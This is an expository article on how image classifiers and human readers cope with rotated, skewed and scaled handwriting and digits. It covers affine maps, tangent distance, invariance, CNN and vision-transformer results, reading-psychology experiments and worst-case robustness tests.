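# Rotation, skew and scaling in machine vision and in human reading of handwriting

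## Rotation, skew and scaling, and what it means to tolerate them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of brightness values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digit 7 or the word "otter". Reading bank cheques was an early commercial use. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a system that was already reading millions of them.

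Handwriting is a hard case because no two people write a digit alike. A person can still read a 7 after it has been turned a little, slanted, enlarged and shifted from the middle of an image towards a corner. But these changes alter the pixel values along every stroke, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly may label the altered version a 1 or a 2. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that photographs raise the same difficulty. Moving a photograph by a single pixel, which nobody would notice, can change the label.

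### The affine map

Turning, slanting, enlarging and shifting are all affine transformations: maps of the image plane that keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Put the origin at the centre of the picture, with x running to the right and y upwards. An affine map sends the point (x, y) to the point (x′, y′), where

x′ = a·x + b·y + p
y′ = c·x + d·y + q

The numbers a, b, c and d form a 2-by-2 matrix, and (p, q) is the shift, or translation. The table gives the matrix for each transformation and its effect on a stroke at the point (0, 10), ten pixels above the centre.

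| Transformation | Top row (a, b) | Bottom row (c, d) | New position of (0, 10) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by θ = 30° | cos θ, −sin θ | sin θ, cos θ | (−5, 8.7) | 5.2 pixels |
| Skew by k = 0.3 | 1, k | 0, 1 | (3, 10) | 3 pixels |
| Scaling by s = 1.2 | s, 0 | 0, s | (0, 12) | 2 pixels |
| Shift by (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 10) | 1 pixel |

A rotation by angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(θ/2), so a 30° rotation moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by 2 × 10 × sin 15°, or about 5.2 pixels. The movement is proportional to the distance from the centre. Skew, also called shear, moves each point sideways by an amount that depends only on its height. A skew of 0.3 shifts the top of the digit to the right by 3 pixels and the bottom to the left by 3 pixels, and leaves the middle row in place. It therefore moves a stroke 10 pixels from the centre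 by at most 3 pixels.

The transformations combine by matrix multiplication, so their order matters. Skewing the point (0, 10) and then rotating it puts it at (−2.4, 10.2), whereas rotating it first puts it at (−2.4, 8.7). Rotation here always means in-plane rotation, which turns the flat picture. Turning a chair in a room brings new surfaces into view that no affine map of the photograph can produce.

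MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they resized each digit to fit a box 20 pixels on a side, then placed its centre of mass in the middle of a frame of 28 by 28 pixels. This removes most of the variation in size and position before any classifier receives the picture, but leaves tilt and slant as the writer made them. A stroke reaches at most about ten pixels up or sideways from the centre, and a 30° rotation moves the top of a stroke that tall by about a quarter of the digit's height.

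### What happens to the pixels

The map describes points, but a stored picture consists of pixels on a grid, so software usually works backwards and computes which point of the old picture belongs at each pixel of the new one. That point seldom falls exactly on a pixel. Bilinear interpolation estimates its grey level as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, give an example in which the point lies three quarters of the way from the left column to the right and halfway between two rows. The upper pixels have grey levels 3 and 7, and the lower ones 5 and 9. The value is 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 along the upper row and 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 along the lower row, so halfway between them it is 7. The averaging blurs the picture slightly. For example, a vertical black line one pixel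 wide becomes two grey columns when it is moved half a pixel sideways.

Turning a square photograph by 30° leaves four empty corners, where points of the new picture have no counterpart in the old one. For digits on a blank page, these can be filled with the background value, but filling them with black in a photograph adds wedges that were never in the scene. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried both black filling and mirroring the picture at its edge. They found that a network trained with one kind of filling lost a good deal of accuracy when they tested it with the other. Some apparent sensitivity to rotation may therefore be sensitivity to the border, and experiments on rotated photographs need to check for this.

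Comparing pictures pixel by pixel can also mislead. The usual measure subtracts each pixel from its counterpart, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, and a picture contains a black vertical line one pixel wide and 20 long. If the line shifts sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels lose their ink and 20 others gain it, so the squared distance is 40. Erasing the line gives a distance of only 20, so a blank page counts as more similar to the original than the shifted line does. The measure also can't be used to distinguish a small shift from a large one, since moving the line by eight pixels gives 40 as well.

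The same problem occurs with real digits. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, by Simard, Le Cun and Denker at AT&T Bell Laboratories, shows a handwritten 9 that is closer in pixel distance to a stored 4 than to a stored 9, because the two nines differ in tilt and thickness. The MNIST results give an idea of the effect on accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored digit, had an error rate of 5.0% when it compared the raw images by pixel distance. Deskewing, which slides the rows sideways until the digit's main axis is upright, cut the error rate by about half, to 2.4%.

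Simard, Le Cun and Denker addressed this by changing the distance measure. All the rotated copies of a digit form a curve in the space of possible pictures. Such curves are very crooked. As a 3 moves upwards, for example, a single pixel near the top turns from black to white three times. Close to the original digit, however, a straight tangent line approximates the curve well. With several transformations the line becomes a flat surface, and the tangent distance between two digits is the shortest distance between their surfaces, which a computer can find by ordinary least squares. They used seven transformations. Six span the affine maps, and the seventh thickens or thins the stroke, which no affine map can do but which mattered a great deal in practice. On digits from US mail envelopes, the nearest-neighbour error fell from 5.9% with pixel distance to 2.6% with tangent distance. Two members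 of the group labelled the same test set by hand, with an error of 2.5%.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant to a transformation T if applying T to the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(T(x)) = f(x) for every picture x. It is equivariant if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is a known change to the output that corresponds to T. A program that counts the strokes in a character should be invariant to rotation. A program that returns the coordinates of the topmost corner of a 7 should be equivariant to shifts, because when the digit moves three pixels, the coordinates should too. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which T′ does nothing.

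*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) also describes stability, a weaker property than these two, which means that very small transformations can change the output only slightly. Stability suits the scores inside a classifier better than its final label, because a label cannot change slightly.

A character classifier should not be completely invariant to rotation, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9 and, in many typefaces, a b into a q. In *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023), a program grouped rotated MNIST digits without labels, using features that do not depend on orientation. It did poorly on sixes and nines, and its overall accuracy rose markedly when the researchers removed the nines. *RECON* (2025) reports a similar problem in fully rotation-equivariant networks, which map the two digits to equivalent internal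 descriptions.

Rotated sixes and nines are somewhat easier to tell apart in handwriting than in print, since many writers give the 9 a straight stem and the 6 a curved one. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) contrasts handwriting with photographed house numbers, where rotated sixes and nines usually look identical. This ambiguity does not account for all of the difficulty, because even with sixes and nines removed, a conventional network's error on house numbers rose from 2.09% to 5.39% when the digits could appear at any angle.

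A reader of handwriting needs to tolerate rotation, skew and scaling over a limited range. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) notes that some invariance to rotation is necessary because people naturally write at slightly different angles, but that invariance over the full circle may make 6 and 9 indistinguishable. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) calls this limited tolerance "soft invariance" and describes it as the most common requirement in real problems and the hardest to specify in advance. Tangent distance, one early way of achieving it, uses a flat approximation that holds only near the original image, so a slightly turned 6 stays close to an upright 6 while a 9 stays far away.

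Azulay and Weiss make a separate distinction, based on the pictures rather than the angles. A system with full invariance to shifts gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while one with partial invariance does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. Someone who tests a network only on familiar kinds of picture cannot tell which type of invariance it has.

### Networks and their training

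Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position of the image. In LeNet-5, the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues built into their cheque system, each unit of the first layer computes a weighted sum over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units of one feature map share the same 25 weights, so the map records where in the picture a particular feature occurs, such as an edge or the end of a stroke. When the picture shifts, the feature map shifts with it, which makes convolution equivariant to shifts (approximately, because of the pixel grid and the borders). Convolution has no such property for rotation, because a filter that responds to upright strokes responds less to tilted ones.

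Next, a pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map with one number, the average in LeNet-5 and often the maximum in later networks. LeNet-5 takes one value per 2-by-2 block, which reduces its first maps from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14. This reduction is called subsampling, and the step between the values kept is the stride. LeCun and colleagues reasoned that a network benefits from discarding a feature's exact position, because it matters little to a digit's identity and varies from writer to writer. But pooling does not guarantee invariance even to shifts, as *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) points out. Subsampling can also introduce aliasing, the distortion that arises when samples are too far apart to capture the detail in a signal.

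The design goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which describes a network built to recognise characters regardless of their position. Its layers alternate between cells that detect a feature at one spot and cells that respond if any of several neighbouring detectors does. Fukushima trained it on the digits 0 to 4, repeatedly shown at random positions, and reported that neither a shift nor a slight change of shape or size affected the final response. He did not report the same for rotation. Because CNNs inherited this structure and its purpose, many researchers assumed that CNNs tolerated small shifts and changes of size, and the later failures surprised them.

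A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention, which computes how much each patch should draw on every other. Attention alone ignores the patches' positions, so the network adds a position code to each patch. In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) trained a small ViT on upright printed digits, with each image cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It correctly identified 66.3% of digits turned by 15°, 34.4% at 30°, and 12% at 45°, which is hardly better than guessing. A different position code, computed from the similarities between patches, raised accuracy to 86.2% at 15° and 56.9% at 30° with the rest of the network unchanged. All the digits came from one serif font and the training set contained no rotated examples, so these figures show how well the network tolerates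 rotation without being trained for it, not the best a ViT can reach.

The standard way to train tolerance is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images and keeps their labels. For photographs this commonly means random crops, which vary the position and size of the object. Simard and colleagues at Microsoft applied augmentation to MNIST in 2003. A plain two-layer network had an error rate of 1.6% without augmentation and 1.1% with affine copies. Elastic copies, which shift neighbouring pixels together in random directions to imitate an unsteady hand, reduced this to 0.7%. A CNN had an error rate of 0.6% with affine copies and 0.4% with elastic ones. All these error rates are for ordinary MNIST test digits, so they show better reading of normal handwriting but give little evidence about digits turned by 30°.

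Besides MNIST, the experiments repeatedly use Omniglot and ImageNet. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, most of them unfamiliar to any one reader. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers usually test on 1,000 of its categories.

### Average accuracy, consistency and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 100 upright digits correctly, and a tester then applies the same ten transformations to each digit, one at a time, to make 1,000 images. If the classifier misreads each digit under exactly one transformation, its average accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts a digit as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every transformation, is 0%. If instead it misreads ten digits under all ten transformations and the other ninety under none, its average and worst-case accuracy are both 90%.

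Consistency is the share of random transformations that leave the output unchanged, whether or not the output was right. It is 90% in both of these examples. A program that returned "3" for every picture would have a consistency of 100% but, on equal numbers of each digit, an accuracy of only 10%, so consistency should be reported with accuracy. Azulay and Weiss report the complement of consistency, the chance that the top label changes. They also record how much the top label's probability changes, to rule out the possibility that the label changes only because two labels were nearly tied.

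Worst-case accuracy depends heavily on how thoroughly the tester searches for errors. If each transformation had an independent 10% chance of causing an error, a digit would be classified correctly on all of ten random tries about 35% of the time and on all of fifty tries about 0.5% of the time, with no change in average accuracy. Two worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of transformations and the same search method. Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid of 775 combinations for each image: five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles up to 30° in either direction.

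## How people read tilted letters, digits and handwriting

People have no trouble reading a digit turned by 30°, even when a network misreads it. Psychologists have found that adults can name a single printed letter or digit at any angle, even upside down, with hardly any errors and little or no delay. When reading words, people slow down sharply and make more mistakes past a tilt of about 60°, and there is some evidence that tilt impairs the reading of handwriting more than print.

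### Naming single characters

In *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits*, Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues (1978) projected the capital letters G, J and R and the digits 2, 5 and 7 onto a screen one at a time and asked eight students to name each as quickly as they could. Each character appeared at six orientations, 60° apart, in both normal and mirror-reversed form, which made 72 slides. Each student went through the set twice, and none made more than three errors (about 2%) in the 144 trials.

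Naming took around 600 milliseconds (ms). The time depended significantly on the angle only for mirror-reversed characters, and only on the first run through the slides. Mirror-reversed characters took about 40 ms longer to name than normal ones, and this difference did not shrink on the second run.

The test used only six characters, all printed, so it did not include the variation found in handwriting. The students had already named each character at every angle from a set of cards, and may have learned to look for a distinguishing feature. Eight students are also too few to rule out a small effect of angle. The slowest orientation took 108 ms longer than the fastest for the normal 7, but only 25 ms longer for the R.

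Later work makes the small set of characters less of a worry. *Why Is Word Recognition Impaired by Disorientation* (Koriat and Norman, 1989) describes an experiment in which Eley trained people to recognise 20 unfamiliar letter-like symbols, then tested them with the symbols at different orientations. Angle had no effect, regardless of how much they had practised. Eley also found no systematic effect of angle with visually complex Japanese characters.

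Corballis and colleagues also ran a version that didn't involve naming. Six students each watched for one target character, pressing one button when it appeared and another for anything else. They made errors on about 2% of trials, and the angle did not measurably affect their speed. At 45°, Santomauro and colleagues' small vision transformer did hardly better than guessing, though the students had been reading for most of their lives.

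### Mental rotation

One explanation for this tolerance is that people turn the character upright in their minds and then recognise it. The psychologist Irvin Rock proposed something like this in 1973. In the same year, Cooper and Shepard published an experiment in which people clearly seemed to turn characters in their minds, but for a purpose other than recognising them.

Cooper and Shepard used the same six characters and asked people to decide whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. Response times rose steeply as the character was tilted further from upright, and were longest when it was upside down. The usual interpretation is that people rotate a mental image of the character until it is upright, which takes longer the further it has to turn, and then compare it with the form they remember. Psychologists call this mental rotation. In an earlier study with the same characters, Corballis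 and two co-workers recorded response times of about 890 ms for upright characters and 1,370 ms for inverted ones. Half a turn therefore added 480 ms, or about 2.7 ms per degree.

At that speed, a turn of 60° would take 160 ms. In the naming experiment, response times never changed by more than 58 ms between neighbouring orientations, even for mirror-reversed characters on the first run, where angle had the greatest effect. So people can't have been rotating every character before naming it, though Corballis and colleagues allow that they may sometimes have done so to check a first impression.

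There is also a logical reason to think that people identify a character before they rotate it. To turn a character upright, a viewer must know which way to turn it, and for an R lying on its side this seems to require knowing that it is an R. Cooper and Shepard found that telling people in advance which character was coming saved them about 100 ms, whatever its angle. If people needed to rotate a character to identify it, the saving should grow with the angle.

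Corballis and colleagues used 24 more students to test whether people recognise a character before they judge its orientation. Half watched for a particular character at any orientation, and the other half watched for a particular orientation of any character. Students took 742 ms on average to confirm that an upright character was upright, but only 604 ms to identify an upside-down one. People generally seem to know what a character is before they know how it is turned. This conclusion is tentative, because judging an angle may be harder than recognising a letter. But that should matter least for upright characters, which are the most familiar, and the difference still appeared for them.

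The extra 40 ms for mirror-reversed characters remains puzzling if people need mental rotation to tell whether a character is reversed, because the delay arises before they have rotated anything. Corballis and colleagues suggest that seeing a shape leaves a memory of both the shape and, more weakly, its mirror image. A reversed R would then match only the weaker memory. The match would be slower, but the difference would be too slight for the viewer to notice the reversal.

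### Limits for single characters

The letters b, d, p and q are an exception because each becomes another when turned or reflected, so nobody can name them correctly from their shape alone. Kolers and Perkins, in *Orientation of letters and errors in their recognition* (1969), asked ten students to read aloud pages of randomly ordered letters. Some pages were normal, and others had letters that were upside down, mirror-reversed or both. The students made 23 errors on about 20,000 letters in normal orientation, read from left to right, and misnamed about 4% of the letters on the transformed pages.

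Errors varied widely by letter. On transformed pages of separately spaced letters, the students misnamed b 22% of the time but f, which was nearly as common, only 2% of the time. A b turned upside down looks like a q, but students who misread it seldom said "q" and far more often said "d". This suggests they had allowed for the letter being upside down but lost track of left and right. Kolers and Perkins found that under the other transformations, too, people confused a letter with its mirror image more readily than they forgot which way up it was.

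In a companion paper, Kolers and Perkins also reported that students took 134 ms longer to name each upside-down letter than each normal one, and 232 ms longer when the letter was both upside down and mirror-reversed. These delays are much larger than any in the naming experiment of Corballis and colleagues, who offer two reasons for the difference: Kolers and Perkins included b, d, p and q, and their students had to scan along lines of letters, while Corballis's students looked at one character at a time.

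Short viewing times also limit how well people read tilted characters. Koriat and Norman describe a 1984 experiment in which Jolicoeur and Landau flashed single characters and then covered them with a masking pattern. The proportion of errors rose markedly with the angle. Jolicoeur and Landau argued that people identify letters so fast that ordinary reaction times are too coarse to reveal the effect of tilt. If so, a tilted letter takes slightly more work to identify than an upright one, but a reader with enough time will still get it right. Experiments on objects in unusual poses need the same caution, because viewing time can determine how well people do.

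Small tilts seem to matter even less than large ones. Koriat and Norman (1985), in *Mental rotation and visual familiarity*, found that in mental rotation a slight tilt made relatively little difference to the time people needed for normal letters. For mirror-reversed letters, the time rose almost linearly with tilt, even at small angles. One possible explanation is that people often see familiar letters slightly tilted, so their memory of each letter covers a range of angles, whereas they rarely see reversed letters. If so, part of human tolerance to tilt comes from experience, much as a network can acquire it from augmented training images.

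### Rotated words

In 1968 Kolers timed people reading 310-word passages. Upside-down text took them nearly three times as long as normal text, and still two and a half times as long after several days of practice. This slowdown is surprising if people can name an upside-down letter about as fast as an upright one.

In *Reading Rotated Words*, Koriat and Norman (1985) measured how much harder words become to read as the angle of rotation increases. Students at the University of Haifa saw strings of Hebrew letters and pressed one key if the string was a word and another if it was not, a task called lexical decision. In one experiment, 18 students judged strings of two to five letters at 18 orientations, 20° apart.

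The students were as fast with words tilted up to 40° as with upright words, and long words took no more time than short ones. At 60° they were slightly slower, by about the same amount for words of every length. Their times rose steeply between 60° and 120°, especially for longer words. By 120°, each additional letter added about 220 ms to the time for a word, and the students slowed no further at larger tilts.

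The table gives the results of a separate experiment with 12 students, in which three-letter and four-letter words had the same width on the screen. The results show that the number of letters matters and not just the size of the word.

| Tilt from upright | Three letters: time | Three letters: errors | Four letters: time | Four letters: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 690 ms | 1.4% | 725 ms | 0.7% |
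| 60° | 735 ms | 2.8% | 789 ms | 0.3% |
| 120° | 1,125 ms | 6.6% | 1,378 ms | 10.1% |
| 180° | 1,125 ms | 7.6% | 1,426 ms | 6.9% |

The students answered correctly most of the time at every angle. But they had only two keys to choose from, so a guess would have been right half the time, and error rates of 7% or 10% understate how often they had difficulty.

The pattern suggests that skilled readers take in all the letters of an upright word together but read a strongly tilted word letter by letter. The cause of the difficulty at intermediate angles is less obvious. To test whether it was the tilt of the individual letters, Koriat and Norman compared ordinary words rotated as a whole with strings of upright letters placed along a sloping line. Students were slower with the upright letters at both 30° and 70°, and the disadvantage was greater at 70°. If tilted letters were the problem, the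 upright ones should have helped, at least at 70°.

The two researchers returned to the question in 1989 and concluded that rotation mainly disrupts the order of the letters. In an upside-down English word, the first letter is on the right, so a reader who recognises every letter may still have to work out whether the word is "was" or "saw".

Their experiments used a figure that can be read as either the letter B or the number 13. One group of students saw it among letters, and another saw it among two-digit numbers. When the numbers were 13, 26, 45 and 70, angle had very little effect, and students took only about 20 ms longer with upside-down figures. None of these numbers is another one reversed, so students could identify each from its digits without attending to their order. When the numbers were 13, 31, 45 and 54, students had to attend to the order, and angle had a large effect. Angle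 still had no significant effect for students who saw the same figure as a B.

In a further experiment, people judged whether numbers were odd or even. Rotation had a strong effect on numbers such as 32, which becomes odd if its digits are swapped. It had a weaker effect on 24, which is even in either order, and none on 22. Similarly, rotation made two-letter Hebrew words much harder to read if they differed only in the order of their letters, but had much less effect on words with no letters in common.

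This explains why rotation slows reading more for longer words, which have more letters to put in order. In Koriat and Norman's reanalysis of their earlier data, turning a string upside down slowed responses by 339 ms for two letters and 1,100 ms for five. The delay rose almost linearly with the number of letters, and extrapolating to a single letter gives a delay close to zero. That agrees with what Corballis and colleagues found for naming.

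### Where ordinary word reading breaks down

In the Haifa experiments, the difficulty began somewhere between 40° and 60°, and other evidence points to roughly the same range. *Seeing Things From Different Angles* (Allen, Tree and Playfoot, 2026) describes a theory that the brain reads words with detectors for letters and pairs of letters, and that these detectors fail beyond about 40°. The theory is based partly on recordings from cells in the visual cortex of primates. The paper also cites an experiment in which people briefly saw a word at some angle and then read an upright word aloud. Seeing the first word helped people read the second, but it helped less when the first was tilted more than 60°.

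*Investigating the Impact of Presentation Format on Reading Ability* describes KL, a patient with posterior cortical atrophy, a disease that damages the back of the brain. KL read words well at 50° but very poorly at 90°, which suggests that reading a strongly tilted word takes more than the usual reading system. One interpretation is that this system copes with tilts up to about 50°, that readers then need a second system, in the parietal lobes, to imagine the word upright, and that KL's second system no longer worked. This is a single case, and a drop between 50° and 90° doesn't show exactly where the limit lies.

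Allen and colleagues tested healthy readers at 90°, analysing the results of 88 English-speaking students who did an online lexical decision task with strings of four to six letters. Some strings were horizontal, some were turned 90° clockwise, like the title on a book's spine, and the rest ran from top to bottom with each letter upright. Common words took an average of 0.79 seconds when horizontal, 0.99 when rotated and 1.16 when vertical. Accuracy was 96%, 93% and 91% respectively. As in the Haifa study, keeping the letters upright did not help when it meant breaking up the line.

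Rare words took longer than common words in all three formats. The difference was 0.12 seconds for horizontal words, 0.13 for rotated ones and 0.08 for vertical ones, and Allen and colleagues found no significant variation between formats. They conclude that an unusual orientation makes word recognition slower and less accurate without changing how it works. But the evidence doesn't settle whether readers switch to a separate system instead. Someone who reads a rotated word letter by letter must still find it in memory, and common words may be easier to find with either system.

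### Handwriting

Nearly all of these experiments used print, in which every "a" is identical. Handwritten letters vary, and the same shape can stand for different letters. A hurried "d", for example, may look like "cl". A reader who finds this shape before "oor" will settle on "door", because "cloor" is not a word. Barnhart and Goldinger (2010), in *Interpreting Chicken-Scratch*, argued that for this reason knowledge of words matters more in reading handwriting than in reading print.

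The argument draws on a standard model of reading in which partly recognised letters bring to mind the words that contain them, and those words in turn strengthen the letters that fit. Readers identify clearly printed letters too quickly for the word to help much, but letters in untidy handwriting remain uncertain for longer, so the word can help to identify them. Barnhart and Goldinger found that properties of the whole word, such as how common it is and how easily it calls up a mental image, affected the reading of cursive handwriting more than the reading of print.

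If readers depend more on the whole word in handwriting than in print, then rotation, which disrupts the word's arrangement, should make handwriting harder to read than it makes print. Jason Barton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The inversion effect in word recognition* with 20 readers of Farsi and 20 readers of Punjabi, none of whom could read the other language. In each trial, people saw a word for 1.25 seconds and then had to pick it out from three words of the same length with the same first and last letters. The words were all in computer fonts or all in handwriting. The correct choice was always in a different font or hand from the original, so people could not just match the pictures.

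In their own language, turning the words upside down lowered people's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for fonts and 5.1 points for handwriting, and slowed them by about half a second in both cases. In the unfamiliar language, it made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. The difficulty of upside-down words therefore comes from experience of reading them upright, not from the shapes themselves.

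The extra loss of accuracy for handwriting was statistically significant but small. Each person saw 54 words of each kind in each orientation, so a difference of 2.4 points is little more than one additional error per person. People also did better with upside-down words in their own language than with upright words in the other language, so inversion removed only part of their skill.

*The Word Superiority Effect*, a preprint on two groups of 20 Farsi and Punjabi readers, casts doubt on Barnhart and Goldinger's explanation. The researchers briefly showed a four-letter word or a made-up word and asked which of two letters it had contained. People usually do better with real words, and this advantage indicates how much the whole word helps them identify its letters. In the readers' own language, the advantage was about 13 percentage points for fonts and 10 for handwriting, the reverse of what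 Barnhart and Goldinger predict. Turning the words upside down reduced it from about 15 points to 7. Rotation therefore appears to make the whole word less helpful, but readers in this experiment didn't rely on the whole word more for handwriting. Inverted handwriting may be hard partly because its letters are less clear even when upright.

Readers identified letters more accurately overall in upside-down strings (86%) than in upright ones (79%). This goes against most of the evidence on reading, and neither explanation predicts it.

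Handwriting also differs from print in its slant. Barnhart and Goldinger (2013), in *Rotation Reveals the Importance of Configural Cues in Handwritten Word Perception*, turned handwritten and computer-printed words by 90° in each direction. Handwritten words became much harder to recognise when turned in the direction of their natural slant, usually clockwise, than when turned the other way. This difference was smaller for print.

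A rough calculation suggests that a word written with a forward slant could be harder to read after a clockwise quarter turn than after an anticlockwise one. A skew of 0.3 tilts the upright strokes of the letters by about 17° clockwise. A quarter turn then leaves them 107° from upright if it is clockwise and 73° if it is anticlockwise. In Koriat and Norman's experiment with printed Hebrew, reading difficulty rose fastest in this range. Each letter added 55 ms to the time for a word at 80° and 145 ms at 100°.

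Slant fits Barnhart and Goldinger's result better than the direction of reading does. Koriat and Norman also found clockwise turns harder, and suggested that this might be because Hebrew runs from right to left, so a word turned clockwise has to be read upwards. But an English word turned clockwise reads downwards, and Barnhart and Goldinger still found this direction harder. Their experiment does not show how much slant a reader can tolerate in an otherwise level line, though people read sloping handwriting every day, which suggests that moderate slant causes little trouble.

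### Size and position

Experiments with familiar letters can't show whether people tolerate changes of size and position automatically or have learned to, because every reader has already seen these letters in many sizes and positions. Han, Roig and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2020 study in *Scientific Reports* by flashing Korean letters to people who had never learned them. After seeing a letter once, people could recognise it well at a different size. They were less tolerant of changes in position, and how much they tolerated depended on the letter's size and where it appeared in the visual field.

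Blything, Biscione and Bowers disputed the second finding. They argued that Han and colleagues had used the wrong baseline and so underestimated people's tolerance of shifts. In their view, the same data show almost complete tolerance in some conditions. The baseline matters because people see less sharply away from the centre of their gaze, so a letter there is harder to recognise even if it has not moved since they first saw it.

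## Small rotations and shifts of digits and photographs: the MIT experiments

A person who can read an upright digit can nearly always read it at a tilt of 30°. Engstrom and colleagues at MIT tested whether the same is true of image classifiers. They rotated each test picture by up to 30° about its centre, then shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width in each direction. Networks that scored well on the original pictures misclassified at least one altered version of most of them.

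The group used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as frogs and lorries. The MNIST network was a small CNN, and the other two were ResNets, a deeper type of CNN that was then standard for photographs. The largest shift was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet, whose pictures were 299 pixels wide. To find the worst case, the group searched the grid of 775 settings described earlier, in which the angles were 2° apart and the shifts for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 1.5 pixels apart.

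### Random and worst-case accuracy

These are the results for networks with standard training:

| Pictures | Untransformed | One random transformation | Worst of ten random | Gradient search | Worst on the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

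Random transformations lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 5 percentage points, while the worst transformation on the grid for each digit lowered it by 73. Most digits failed at only a few settings. The error rate of 5.8% means that the network averaged about 45 wrong answers per digit across the 775 settings, yet 74% of digits had at least one setting that produced an error.

Some digits are much more fragile than others. If every random transformation had an independent 5.8% chance of causing an error, 55% of digits would survive ten tries and almost none would survive 775. The actual figures were 73% and 26%. About a tenth of the digits that the network originally read correctly failed at a fifth or more of the grid settings.

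Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did on all three sets, and combining them lowered it much more than either alone. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy was 89.8% with shifts only, 71.0% with rotations only and 26.0% with both. The network could read many digits at every angle when they were centred and at every position when they were upright, but not when both changed, so a test that varies one thing at a time would miss these failures.

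### Why gradient search misses most of the failures

Trying 775 versions of every picture is slow. Researchers who study deliberate attacks on networks usually guide their search with the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Software can calculate how a slight change in the angle or shift would change the loss, so a search can start from a random setting and repeatedly step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the attacker alters individual pixels, this method reliably finds changes that are close to the worst possible.

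Gradient search worked badly for rotations and shifts. After 200 steps, it reduced accuracy on the two sets of photographs about as much as a single random transformation did. Ten random tries lowered accuracy more on every set, even though they require no knowledge of the network's internal workings. Anyone who relied on gradient search would have estimated the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy at 63%, when it was below 3%.

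Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift. For photographs, the plots have many low peaks, and a search that climbs one of them stops at its top. For digits, the plots have large flat areas with no slope for the search to follow. The angles that cause errors are also scattered, so a network may label a photograph wrongly at one angle, correctly a few degrees further on, and wrongly again after that.

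Two earlier methods instead measured the smallest transformation that changes the label. Fawzi and Frossard introduced the first, Manitest, in 2015, and Engstrom and colleagues credit them with first showing that small rotations and shifts can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Manitest measures distance along the curved surface formed by a picture's transformed copies, which tangent distance only approximates. It searches a grid of transformations, starting from the original picture and moving outwards until the label changes. This guarantees that it finds the smallest label-changing transformation on the grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters that can vary.

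Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) proposed a faster method, ManiFool, in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*. At each step, it finds the pixel change that would most weaken the current label, keeps only the part that a transformation could produce, and moves a short way in that direction. It runs a separate search for each of the most likely wrong labels and keeps the shortest route. On 1,000 MNIST digits that could be shifted, rotated and resized, ManiFool took about 3 seconds per digit and Manitest about 30.

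ManiFool also follows gradients, so Engstrom and colleagues doubted that it comes close to the true minimum. On MNIST, at least, it did, finding distances 1% to 9% longer than Manitest's, depending on which transformations were allowed. The comparison did not include photographs, where the many low peaks should make the search harder.

ManiFool's tests on ImageNet covered all affine transformations, including skew and scaling. ManiFool found transformations that changed the network's label, though the change to the image was sometimes too small to see. Within one family of networks, deeper versions were harder to fool, requiring larger transformations. However, the 18-layer ResNet was easier to fool than VGG-16, an older and shallower design, so depth was not the only factor.

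### Cropping and pixel noise

Turning or shifting a photograph pushes part of it out of the frame, so the networks may have failed because content was missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture in view, and trained new networks on the results. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content can't explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues did not repeat the check on MNIST, but its digits have a blank margin of about four pixels, so a shift of three pixels rarely cuts anything off.

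Even with the black canvas, the black border itself could still affect accuracy. But when the group filled the border with mirrored parts of the image instead of black on CIFAR-10, the standard network's worst-case accuracy was still only 5.4%, so the black border can't be the main cause either.

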